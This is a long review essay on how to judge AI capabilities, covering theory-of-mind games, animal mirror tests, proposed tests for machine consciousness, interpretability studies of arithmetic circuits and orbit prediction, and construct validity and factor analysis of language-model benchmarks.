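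In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 play repeated rounds of rock-paper-scissors, and renamed the moves J, Q and Z so that it couldn't rely on familiar wording. GPT-5 adjusted to opponents who reasoned at different depths about its next move, and did better than the human participants. Together with Ackerman's game, this is good evidence that recent models can use information about what others believe.

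Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, attribute much of the remaining disagreement to two meanings of "theory of mind". Some researchers mean giving the same answers as people, and others mean reaching those answers by the same computation. The games are evidence of theory of mind in the first sense. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) addressed the second in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, and found that parts of a model that respond to false beliefs also respond to out-of-date photographs and copied variables in computer code.

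### The mirror test

In 1970 the psychologist Gordon Gallup gave chimpanzees a mirror for ten days. At first they treated the reflection as another chimpanzee, but later they used it to groom parts of their bodies they couldn't otherwise see. Gallup then anaesthetised them and put red dye on an eyebrow ridge and an ear. After waking they hardly touched the marks until he brought back the mirror, so the dye probably wasn't irritating them. Chimpanzees with no experience of mirrors ignored the marks, and so did monkeys. Gallup concluded that the chimpanzees recognised themselves and had a concept of self.

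Robert Epstein, Robert Lanza and B. F. Skinner trained pigeons to do something similar in 1981. They rewarded the birds for pecking blue dots on their own bodies and, separately, for using a mirror to find dots that had appeared behind them. The researchers then put a dot on each bird's breast and fitted a bib that stopped the bird from seeing it directly. When they uncovered a mirror, all three pigeons pecked towards the hidden dot. Nobody had rewarded them for this combination, but they had learned both parts. Epstein and colleagues argued that this training was enough to explain the birds' success, without assuming that they had a concept of self.

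A pass by an untrained chimpanzee is better evidence of self-recognition, because training can't explain it. The pigeon results show that the test's value depends on the animal's history, but they don't show that chimpanzees pass in the same way. Hu and colleagues make a similar point with an imaginary robot whose only rule is to raise its arm to its forehead when it detects a red dot. The robot would pass the mirror test without recognising itself, but the test could still be a good one for children.

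The most disputed pass of the mark test is by the cleaner wrasse, a small fish that eats parasites off larger ones. *If a fish can pass the mark test* (2019) explains that the species is good at spotting coloured specks on skin and has a reason to react to them. The researchers marked the fish on the throat. A wrasse has no hands, so they counted scraping the throat against a surface as an attempt to remove the mark. A wrasse that mistook its reflection for another fish with a parasite would probably bite the mirror, and so fail the test.

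In *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness*, a commentary on the study, the primatologist Frans de Waal found the behaviour hard to interpret. For example, he thought it speculative to say that fish swimming upside down in front of the mirror were exploring how the reflection followed their movements. He also thought it generous to describe the time that marked fish spent near the mirror as self-inspection.

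Further experiments answered some of the doubts. In *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish*, Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues (2022) reported that all 14 new fish scraped their throats after receiving a brown mark, but only when they had a mirror. Blue and green marks did not have this effect. A brown mark looks like a parasite, so the fish may have had no reason to remove the blue and green ones. Animals of other species that fail the test may also have seen the mark and not cared about it.

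All ten fish passed the mirror test in *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans*, published in 2023. *The ability of teleost fishes to recognize individual faces* describes how the experiments also used photographs. Before seeing a mirror, the fish were aggressive towards photographs of themselves and of strangers. After passing the test, they were much less aggressive towards their own picture than towards a stranger's.

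Irritation can't explain the photograph results, which make it likely that the wrasse recognises its own face. It may still not be self-aware in a richer sense. Children start to recognise themselves in mirrors at about the age when they begin to say "me" and show embarrassment, which makes their test results easier to interpret. There is much less supporting evidence of that kind for a fish.

### Tests for consciousness

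The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner proposed an AI Consciousness Test for subjective experience, such as feeling pain or seeing red. An examiner asks the machine about ideas like swapping bodies or surviving the death of one's body. According to FQxI's *Susan Schneider's Artificial Consciousness Test featured in Vox*, the test is based on the assumption that some questions are easy for anyone who has had experiences but that a machine without experiences would get them wrong.

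That assumption fails if the machine has learned from people how to talk about experience. Schneider and Turner therefore require developers to keep information about how people do this away from the machine while they build it. No leading language model meets this condition, since all have learned from huge amounts of human writing. Deleting every discussion of consciousness from that writing might not be enough, because novels, diaries and restaurant reviews also describe what experiences are like.

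In their 2023 essay *What has feelings?*, the philosophers Jonathan Birch and Kristin Andrews called this difficulty the gaming problem. Researchers look for behavioural signs of feeling in animals, such as tending a wound or giving up something valuable to avoid harm. A hermit crab, for example, will leave its shell to escape an electric shock, but is less willing to leave a better shell. The crab did not learn this behaviour from descriptions of pain, whereas a language model trained on human descriptions of feelings can reproduce the signs whether or not it feels anything. Its fluent talk about feelings is therefore almost no evidence that it has them.

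Eric Schwitzgebel has defended a related "mimicry argument", the subject of a chapter in his *AI and Consciousness* (2026). A wasp's stripes are good evidence that it can sting, but a harmless hoverfly has similar stripes because resembling a wasp protects it. Once we know why the hoverfly has them, they are no longer evidence of a sting. If a machine talks like a conscious being because its makers trained it to imitate people, its talk is weaker evidence of consciousness for the same reason. The machine may still be conscious, but we would need some other reason to think so.

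Keeping a machine away from human talk would remove this explanation, but might still not settle whether the machine is conscious. Udell and Schwitzgebel (2021), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, argue that the test has an "audience problem". People who think the right behaviour is enough for consciousness don't need such an elaborate test. Those who think consciousness also depends on how a machine works inside should doubt that any conversation can establish it. A pass would be unlikely to persuade Bishop, for example, who is sceptical about machine consciousness in general in *Is Anyone Home?* (2018).

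Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and 17 colleagues, including Birch and Schwitzgebel, proposed an alternative in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They took 14 indicators from scientific theories of consciousness and suggested checking how many a system has. According to global workspace theory, for example, information becomes conscious when a central system with limited capacity makes it available to many specialised parts of the brain. Researchers can check a machine's design for a similar arrangement, and its ability to imitate human conversation wouldn't affect the result. Butlin and his colleagues judged that no AI system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one with the indicators.

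This approach assumes that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness. A long list of indicators won't persuade anyone who rejects that assumption, as Searle does, so the audience problem returns. The theories also disagree, which makes it unclear how much weight each indicator should have, and a simple program might satisfy several indicators. Scientists developed these theories by studying people and other animals. A global workspace may explain why a person is conscious of one thing and not another, but the person also has a living brain with many other features, some of which may be necessary too.

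Those who trust behavioural evidence can add that the theories themselves rest on behaviour. Researchers typically show people an image so briefly that they only sometimes report seeing it, then compare their brain activity in the two cases. If nobody had trusted the reports, the theories would have no data to explain. *The Functionalist Case for Machine Consciousness*, another forum post, points out that we can't observe anyone else's experience directly and that we rely partly on how well they reason about it. It also acknowledges that a model's skill at this may come from its training.

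Behaviour would be much stronger evidence if the machine met Schneider and Turner's condition of never having encountered human talk of experience. If such a machine began to wonder, unprompted, whether it could outlive its body, imitation would be a poor explanation. Udell and Schwitzgebel, in *This Test for Machine Consciousness Has an Audience Problem*, welcome the attempt to design such a test but point out that a well-designed machine could in theory still fake the right answers. In practice, it would also be hard to find enough text to train a capable model after removing everything that reveals what human experience is like.

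## What evidence from inside the system adds

Anyone with a copy of a neural network can read every number inside it, but nobody can measure a human or animal brain so completely. The numbers are either weights, which are set in training and then stay fixed, or activations, which the network calculates for each input. Researchers have used both to show that networks with identical outputs can work quite differently. Using these millions of numbers to explain what a network is doing is harder than reading them, and several explanations may fit equally well.

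### Two ways to add on a clock

A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts 3 hours ends at 1, because a clock starts again after 12. Mathematicians call this modular addition. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to do this addition on a clock with 59 numbers. There are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions, so one test can cover them all. Networks that reached 100% accuracy still used different procedures.

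Two of these procedures begin by placing the numbers around a circle. On an ordinary clock face, 10 is 300° clockwise from the top and 3 is at 90°.

The "clock" procedure adds the angles. The total is 390°, which is one full turn plus 30°, and 1 is at 30°.

The "pizza" procedure finds the midpoint of the straight line between the two numbers. For 10 and 3, this midpoint is about a quarter of the way from the centre to the edge, at an angle of 15°. Every pair that adds up to 1 has its midpoint on the same line through the centre, which runs from 15° to 195°. The midpoint of 6 and 7, for example, is at 195°. The network therefore only has to find the answer whose line is closest to the midpoint. The regions closest to each line look like slices of pizza.

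Both kinds of network give every possible answer c a score and output the answer with the highest. For the numbers a and b, the scores on one circle are roughly

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

where w is the angle between one number and the next. Both scores are normally highest when c is the correct sum. The extra factor in the pizza score shrinks as a and b get further apart on the circle, and is zero when they are opposite each other. On a clock face, the midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 are both at the centre, so the pizza procedure can't tell that one pair makes 8 and the other 10. With 59 numbers no pair is exactly opposite, but some come close. The networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues restricted one pizza network to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%.

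On each of that network's three main circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. This is strong evidence that the network used the pizza procedure, which marking only its final answers would not have revealed. Which procedure a network learned depended largely on its design. The clock procedure needs multiplication, which is easier for networks that rely heavily on attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between words. Only about a third of the single-layer networks clearly arranged the numbers in circles.

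All the networks with perfect scores are capable of modular addition in the dispositional sense. They differ only in mechanism, and whether their mechanisms count as different depends on how much detail the description includes. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), the clock and pizza procedures are both versions of a more general one. In the general procedure, each group of neurons (units that each compute one number) narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and together the groups leave only one.

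### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw a skull. Each takes the coordinates of a point and outputs its colour, so the picture shows everything the network can do. One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures over many generations by choosing their favourites from sets of 15. Kumar and colleagues gave the other the same layout of neurons and trained it in the conventional way to copy the first network's picture, and the two skulls look identical.

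A single neuron's activations across all the points also form a picture. In the Picbreeder network, these pictures become symmetrical early on, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the conventionally trained network, the pictures are a patchwork and become symmetrical only in the final layer. Changing one weight in the Picbreeder network can alter the height of the mouth or make the skull wink, while changing one in the conventionally trained network distorts the picture meaninglessly. The researchers tried to show both networks at their best and published the results for all the other weights.

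The difference doesn't matter if the two networks only have to draw this skull, but Kumar and colleagues argue that it would matter if the networks had to learn something new. A network that uses the same weights for both sides of a face can change both at once, but one that stores the sides separately has to learn each change twice.

They suspect that language models have similar flaws. GPT-3 correctly counted a collection of pencils, pens and erasers in all three attempts, but got the same sum wrong in all three when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. They accept that such failures can disappear in larger models, but suggest that the disorder inside may remain. That is possible, but the skull networks are tiny and GPT-3 dates from 2020. If a large model no longer makes these mistakes, only evidence from inside it could support the claim that the disorder remains.

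### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the paths of the planets very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a model trained to predict orbits would learn anything like Newton's law. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. On new systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

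The researchers then used what they call an inductive bias probe. Many rules can fit a small set of examples, so the way a model fills in the remaining cases reveals which rules its earlier training favours. They trained the model a little further to predict the force on each planet, which by Newton's law is

F = Gm₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and planet, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For our own solar system, they gave the model 1% of the true forces, and it predicted the rest poorly. They also trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and had a program search for a formula that matched its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)). None resembled Newton's law, and three of the five left out distance altogether.

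The same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities. The comparison is a little unfair to the transformer, which had to infer the masses from the positions. That is hard to do for a light planet, whose mass barely affects its path. But the positions determine the distances, so this disadvantage can't explain why distance was missing from the formulas.

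Vafa and colleagues found a similar problem in the board game Othello. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same position, and a model that has learned to track the board should treat those sequences alike when it learns a new task. Models whose preferred moves were legal about 90% of the time often failed to do this. When they trained models to output the board, the boards were often wrong but had the same legal moves as the real ones, so the models had learned enough about the board to predict legal moves but not enough to reconstruct it.

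The inductive bias probe, despite its name, examines a model's behaviour after further training, not its activations. It is a more demanding behavioural test, and a model could fail it because of the further training or because of what it learned before. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) describes the cause as unclear. Vafa and colleagues cite an earlier network that did recover the law of gravity from orbits, after its designers built in Newton's laws of motion.

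### Probing and intervening

An ordinary probe is a simple program that researchers train to predict some property, such as the position on an Othello board, from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. Vafa and colleagues add that a probe may read several different descriptions of the board from the same activations, and can't show which one the network relies on.

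To find out what a network uses, researchers change its activations and see what happens to the output. They can set some activations to zero, or replace them with activations from a different input, which is called activation patching. For example, if patching in the activations for another city makes a model name that city's country, those activations probably help determine the answer.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, shows how the result of an intervention can be misread. A small language model chose between two possible answers to questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect, because the values were nearly the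 same for every question. The model depended on a signal from these neurons, but Yavuz found no evidence that the signal carried information about any particular city. The zeroing result alone could have suggested that the neurons stored facts about capitals.

### How language models add

Researchers can combine many such steps to trace a circuit, a connected part of the network that produces a particular behaviour. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Single neurons usually contribute to many unrelated tasks, so the researchers built a substitute model from 30 million "features". A feature often responds to one recognisable thing, such as adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They mapped how these features affected one another, then tested the map by suppressing or swapping features in the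 original model.

When Claude added 36 and 59, one set of features put the total near 92. Another set produced the last digit from a memorised rule that 6 plus 9 ends in 5. Combining the two gives 95. If this account is complete, a poor estimate should produce errors of exactly ten. For example, an estimate of 88 would give 85, because 88 is closer to 85 than to 95.

When asked how it had got the answer, Claude described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The researchers found the same estimating and last-digit features active in this conversation. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and separately learned to do addition. A correct answer with a sensible explanation is therefore weak evidence that the model used the method it describes.

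The last-digit feature also helped in texts that didn't look like arithmetic. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped Claude predict the year 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that Claude had learned part of a general method and had not just memorised the answer to 36 + 59.

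Other models add differently. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found a version of the clock procedure in GPT-J, an older language model. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It does this even though its activations for the months form a circle, which might suggest that it counts around a clock with 12 positions.

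Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* explains that Llama does the addition on several circles at once. Each circle records the remainder after dividing the sum by a different number. For 6 + 8, the remainder is 0 on the circle for 2 and 4 on the circles for 5 and 10. The circle for 100 gives the sum's approximate size, and together the circles indicate 14. The same neurons do this for ordinary sums, days of the week and months.

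To check that Llama uses the result, the researchers changed the activations that represent the sum, and the month in its answer changed accordingly. However, they had to make the activations many times larger than normal, and Goodfire accepts that the evidence is incomplete. Even so, finding the same mechanism in several tasks gives a reason to expect Llama to succeed on untested sums, which a high score alone does not.

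Circuit tracing doesn't yet work reliably. Lindsey and colleagues say it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes. The substitute model also reproduces the original model imperfectly, and even the successful maps capture only a small part of what happens inside it.

### Several explanations of one network

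Internal evidence can also fit more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied a network small enough to check every circuit. It had two hidden layers of three neurons and had learned XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. A network could compute this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check separately for "A without B" and "B without A".

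Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits in a network that each gave all the right answers on its own. They could interpret the neurons in each circuit as logical steps in about 536 ways on average. They also took two possible procedures and looked for neurons that behaved like the intermediate steps. Across both procedures, they found 159 ways to match neurons to steps so that every intervention had the predicted effect. Most of these explanations were incompatible with one another.

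Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, so the problem may be less severe in language models, which perform many tasks. But they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales has to show why.

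Similar results have since appeared for language models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour equally well. Yavuz gave three small models questions that require two steps. In one, the model had to identify Simba, the hero of *The Lion King*, before it could name the villain, Scar. Replacing the activations of 12 neurons with those from a simpler question, which asked only for the intermediate answer, made the models favour that answer in 28 of 32 cases. In 17 of those 28, two groups with no neurons in common were each enough to change the answer.

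Different circuits can implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, and the researchers varied how common its words were. The circuits for rare and common words looked different, but each also worked on the other kind of word. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers' method did detect a difference when they tested it on small networks known to use two different rules.

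In *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), by contrast, circuits from equally defensible analyses were not interchangeable. Researchers therefore have to test whether two circuits do the same thing, because they can't tell from the wiring alone. Even a circuit's size can depend on a cutoff. In *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026), the smallest group of units that met a 90% standard shrank from four to three during training, although the network's accuracy hardly changed.

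How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues note that any explanation that lets someone predict or control a network may be enough if that is all they want. Finding out which procedure the network uses requires a stricter standard. Ruling out a particular shortcut is often easier than either, because many incompatible explanations may agree that the network doesn't use it.

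### From mechanisms to reasoning

Millière points out that benchmarks are often presented as measures of abstract abilities such as "reasoning" and "understanding", which we define by reference to people, but that a machine may match people's scores by very different means. The clock and pizza networks support his case for studying mechanisms, because even a test of every possible question could not tell them apart by their answers.

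Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, doubts that current research can do the same for complex abilities. Most of the mechanisms found so far concern narrow things, such as facts about Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge or addition. Nobody has yet found a set of internal structures that reliably accounts for everything people would call reasoning. He makes this point in arguing against the theory that a test is valid only if the construct exists and causes the scores.

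Lindsey and colleagues examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They call this genuine two-step reasoning, but they also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin working alongside it, so even this one answer can't be attributed to reasoning or a shortcut alone.

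To find out whether Claude can reason in general, we would need to test it on many more tasks and see how often it works in steps, and on what kinds of problem. We would also have to decide what counts as reasoning, and a complete description of the mechanism might not settle that. Block and McDermott agree about how the machine that stores every conversation works, but disagree about whether we can dismiss it as unintelligent.

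## What many tests together can establish

Psychologists face a similar difficulty when they measure reasoning, memory and anxiety in people without a full account of the mechanisms, and often without an agreed definition. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) argued that psychologists can still justify a test by checking its results against many other results.

### Checking one test against others

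Cronbach and Meehl imagine a "test X" whose scores have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed a psychology exam. A correlation measures how closely two sets of figures rise and fall together, from −1 (perfect opposites) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match). An investigator might conclude that X measures proneness to anxiety, but it might instead measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would also sweat at the news.

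Further results in the example suggest that X measures anxiety rather than ambition. X correlates 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense each student is, and 0.55 with how badly painful electric shocks disrupt a student's thinking. It has almost no correlation with social class or career aims. Ambition would not explain the correlation with the effect of the shocks, and a measure of ambition would probably correlate with career aims.

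Cronbach and Meehl used the term "nomological network", which Trochim's *The Nomological Network* translates as "lawful network", for the relations that a theory predicts between a construct, other constructs and observable behaviour. Evidence is convergent when tests of the same construct agree, and discriminant when tests of unrelated constructs do not correlate.

In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed looking for both kinds of evidence with tests that differ in method as well as in what they measure. Suppose many models take a multiple-choice reasoning test and three other tests. The table gives made-up correlations between the multiple-choice test and each of the others in two cases.

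| Other test | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, written answers | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Emotional intelligence, multiple choice | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Emotional intelligence, written answers | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In case 1, scores on the test agree with scores on another reasoning test, even though the formats differ, and hardly at all with scores on the emotional intelligence tests. In case 2, they agree only with scores on the test that shares its format, so the test probably measures skill at multiple-choice questions. If both reasoning tests had been multiple choice, their scores would have agreed in both cases, and the researchers could not have told the cases apart.

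Cronbach and Meehl point out that when two tests don't correlate, that result alone doesn't show why. Either test may be poor, or the theory that predicts a correlation may be wrong. But a measure can become more trustworthy than the evidence that first supported it. People first accepted thermometers because the readings roughly matched how hot things felt. The readings then turned out to be more regular than touch, and physicists explained why mercury expands, so we now trust a thermometer over a hand when the two differ.

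### Two other accounts of validity

Samuel Messick (1989) and later Michael Kane treated validity as a property of the conclusion drawn from a test score, not of the test itself. The same score may justify one use and not another. Kane compares the reasoning that leads from score to conclusion to a bridge with several spans, which can collapse if one span is weak.

Freiesleben and Zezulka apply this account to ImageNet. The first inference is from the test score to performance on similar pictures, the second is to other collections of pictures, and the third is to image classification in general. The third is weak partly because of the scoring. The ImageNet contest let a model give five labels and counted the answer as correct if one of them matched. A model could therefore pass on a picture of a miniature schnauzer by giving the right label and four absurd ones, such as "shovel", while a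 model that named two other kinds of schnauzer but not the right one would fail. Kane's approach is to narrow the conclusion until the evidence supports it.

In 2004, Denny Borsboom and two colleagues proposed a stricter condition, that a test is valid only if the property it is meant to measure exists and differences in that property cause differences in the scores. A mercury thermometer meets this condition because heat makes the mercury expand. Shoe size predicts children's reading scores because both increase with age, but it is not a valid measure of reading ability, since reading better doesn't make feet grow. A supporter of Cronbach and Meehl would also reject shoe size, but on the grounds that it doesn't fit the rest of the network. For example, a term of extra reading lessons wouldn't change it.

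### Measuring reasoning in a language model

Freiesleben thinks the network account suits language models best, and shows how researchers could use it to measure reasoning. They would start with a theory, such as the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities. In that theory, reasoning is one of several broad abilities, each made up of narrow tasks, and the broad abilities should correlate with one another.

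The next step would be to build a benchmark for each narrow task. One task might be to continue sequences such as 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, where the answer is 21. Two independently built benchmarks for this task should give similar results. Anyone using the scores to choose a model for filling in tax forms should also check that the scores predict success with tax forms.

The researchers then take a weighted average of the task scores as the reasoning score and test the theory's predictions across many models. The score should correlate with working memory but not with emotional intelligence. If either prediction fails, they have to revise the benchmarks or the theory. Some studies suggest that language models can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, which would conflict with the first prediction. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because their design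 is less mature than that of psychological tests. However, researchers who always blamed the benchmarks could never discover that the theory was wrong about machines.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, objects to starting from a theory of human abilities, because models differ too much from people. Freiesleben accepts that the network may have to change, but wants "reasoning" to keep roughly the meaning that readers give it. Both concerns are reasonable. If researchers revise the network until it fits the models, they may measure something real that readers would not call "reasoning".

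Supporters of Borsboom can reply that correlations of any size are not enough, because several causes can produce the same pattern. Freiesleben answers that a real causal structure would also produce correlations, so finding the expected ones is at least necessary. That is true, but something other than reasoning could still have produced them. Borsboom's supporters could also accept that nobody can yet measure reasoning in a model. Freiesleben finds this too restrictive, since words for capabilities help people describe and predict what models do.

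He objects that Messick and Kane's account offers little help in working out what reasoning is. But Kane already held that claims about theoretical constructs usually need a nomological network, so Kane's supporters can adopt the network and add their own question about use. For the person with the tax forms, that question matters more than whether the score should be called reasoning.

### How 445 benchmarks measure up

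Few designers do this much checking. Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 conference articles, mostly published between 2020 and 2024, and 29 expert reviewers examined the 445 that introduced a suitable language-model benchmark. Of these articles, 78.2% included a definition of what the benchmark was meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were of a contested concept, such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

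Only 17.1% of the benchmark papers chose any of their items at random from a defined set of tasks. Another 12.3% relied entirely on easily available data, and a further 27% did so in part. Just over a third (35.2%) compared their benchmark with others for a similar construct, which is the minimum needed for convergent evidence.

These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers read the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released but didn't publish at one of the main conferences.

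Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations for benchmark designers. Designers should define the construct, keep unrelated skills out of the score and choose items that represent the whole task. When they reuse an older dataset, they should explain its weaknesses and report how the results changed. They should also check for contamination, use statistics to compare models, study the models' errors and explain why the benchmark supports their conclusions.

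They judge GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, but recommend measuring reading comprehension and logical reasoning separately. A model could answer with an expression such as 3 × (12 − 5) and leave the calculation to the grader, so that arithmetic slips don't affect the score. They would want a clearer argument before anyone treated the score as a measure of general logical reasoning.

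Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists test a nomological network as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so the validity of many popular psychological measures is unknown.

### Rankings that survive a new test

Despite these faults, benchmarks have often ranked models correctly, as the rebuilt ImageNet test showed. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, also rebuilt the test for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures. Accuracy fell there too, by 3% to 15%, and again the order of the models barely changed. Each percentage point gained on an old test corresponded to a gain of more than one point on the new one.

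Recht and colleagues attribute the drop to slightly harder pictures. If it had come from researchers' years of tuning models to the old tests, the newest models should have lost the most, but the more accurate, recent models lost less. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a more demanding check with ImageNot, a collection of noisy web pictures designed to differ from ImageNet. Six well-known methods that had improved results on ImageNet brought similar gains when researchers trained them from scratch on ImageNot.

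In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems introducing his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2026), the computer scientist Moritz Hardt accepts nearly all the usual criticisms of benchmarks. But he argues that benchmarks have still driven progress, because model rankings carry over from one dataset to another even though accuracies don't. He calls rankings "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks".

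Hardt doubts that this stability extends to language models. The models compared on ImageNet all trained on the same pictures, but language models differ in how much they have trained on the type of question in the test. His group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems reports that language models' rankings agree poorly between benchmarks, but agree much better after every model has trained on the same examples for each task. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a similar improvement for GSM8K and MathQA, another set of mathematics problems, using a method that needs no separate training examples.

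Combining many tests into one leaderboard adds another problem, which Hardt compares to counting votes. Suppose model A beats model B on three tests and loses to it on two. A's average rank is 1.4 and B's is 1.6, so A leads. Then a weaker model, C, is added. It comes last on the three tests that A won but second on the other two, where A drops to third. A's average rank becomes 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6, so B now leads, although neither model has changed. Averaging scores instead of ranks avoids this, but gives more weight to the tests on which the models' scores differ most.

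Hardt considers today's benchmarks broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). Sanmi Koyejo is also cautious about the ImageNet result, treating it in *Compass and certificate* as proof that rankings can survive a harder test of the same kind, but not that they survive contamination or training aimed at the test. Even a perfect ranking doesn't show how good the best model is, just as the top student in a class may still have failed the exam.

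### One factor behind many scores

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman explained this by a general factor that affects performance on all the tests. Language models show the same pattern. Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73 among twelve tests given to 591 models.

A factor model explains such correlations by a few hidden quantities. With one factor, a model's score on test i is

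Sᵢ = λᵢF + Eᵢ

where F is the model's level on the factor, λᵢ (the loading) is how strongly the test depends on it, and Eᵢ is whatever affects only that test. Suppose the scores and the factor all have a variance of 1, and the errors are independent of the factor and of one another. Only F then connects two tests, so the correlation between them is

λᵢλⱼ

If three tests have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on F, their correlations should be 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. If the last two tests correlate at 0.80, they must share something besides F, and the researcher adds a second factor. The number of factors found depends heavily on the rule for when to stop adding them. One group of researchers found three factors in 27 tasks, and another found eight in 44 benchmarks.

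Kearns suggests that even faulty benchmarks can give a good estimate of a capability if there are enough of them, because errors average out. This works for errors that differ from test to test. If every pair among k tests has a correlation of r, the share of the variance in their average score that comes from what they have in common is

r / (r + (1 − r)/k)

If every pair of tests correlates at r = 0.79, the element they have in common accounts for 79% of the variance in scores on one test and about 98% of the variance in the average of twelve. The average is therefore a precise measure of that element, whether it is reasoning or practice at exam-style questions, but adding similar tests can't reveal which it is.

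### Does the general factor only measure size?

Larger language models usually score higher on almost everything, so scores on different tasks would be correlated even if the skills were otherwise separate. Kearns examined 4,395 models from a public leaderboard on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles about language and logic. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64 and fell to 0.48 after he removed the effect of model size, so size explains only part of it.

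In a standard factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the tasks' shared variance. Size explained 47% of the variation in that factor. Kearns concludes that what earlier researchers had taken for a general ability was mostly a proxy for size.

He then built a model in which size affects several capabilities, and these affect the scores. Scores can't fall much below guessing or rise above 100%, so he used an S-shaped curve:

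score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−α(x − β)))

Here c is the score from guessing, x combines the model's capabilities with some error, β is the difficulty of the task, and α is how sharply the score rises with x. The combined model had three main factors rather than one dominant factor. They accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance, and seemed to correspond to simple listing and parsing, reasoning with some feel for language, and problems that require keeping track of many steps.

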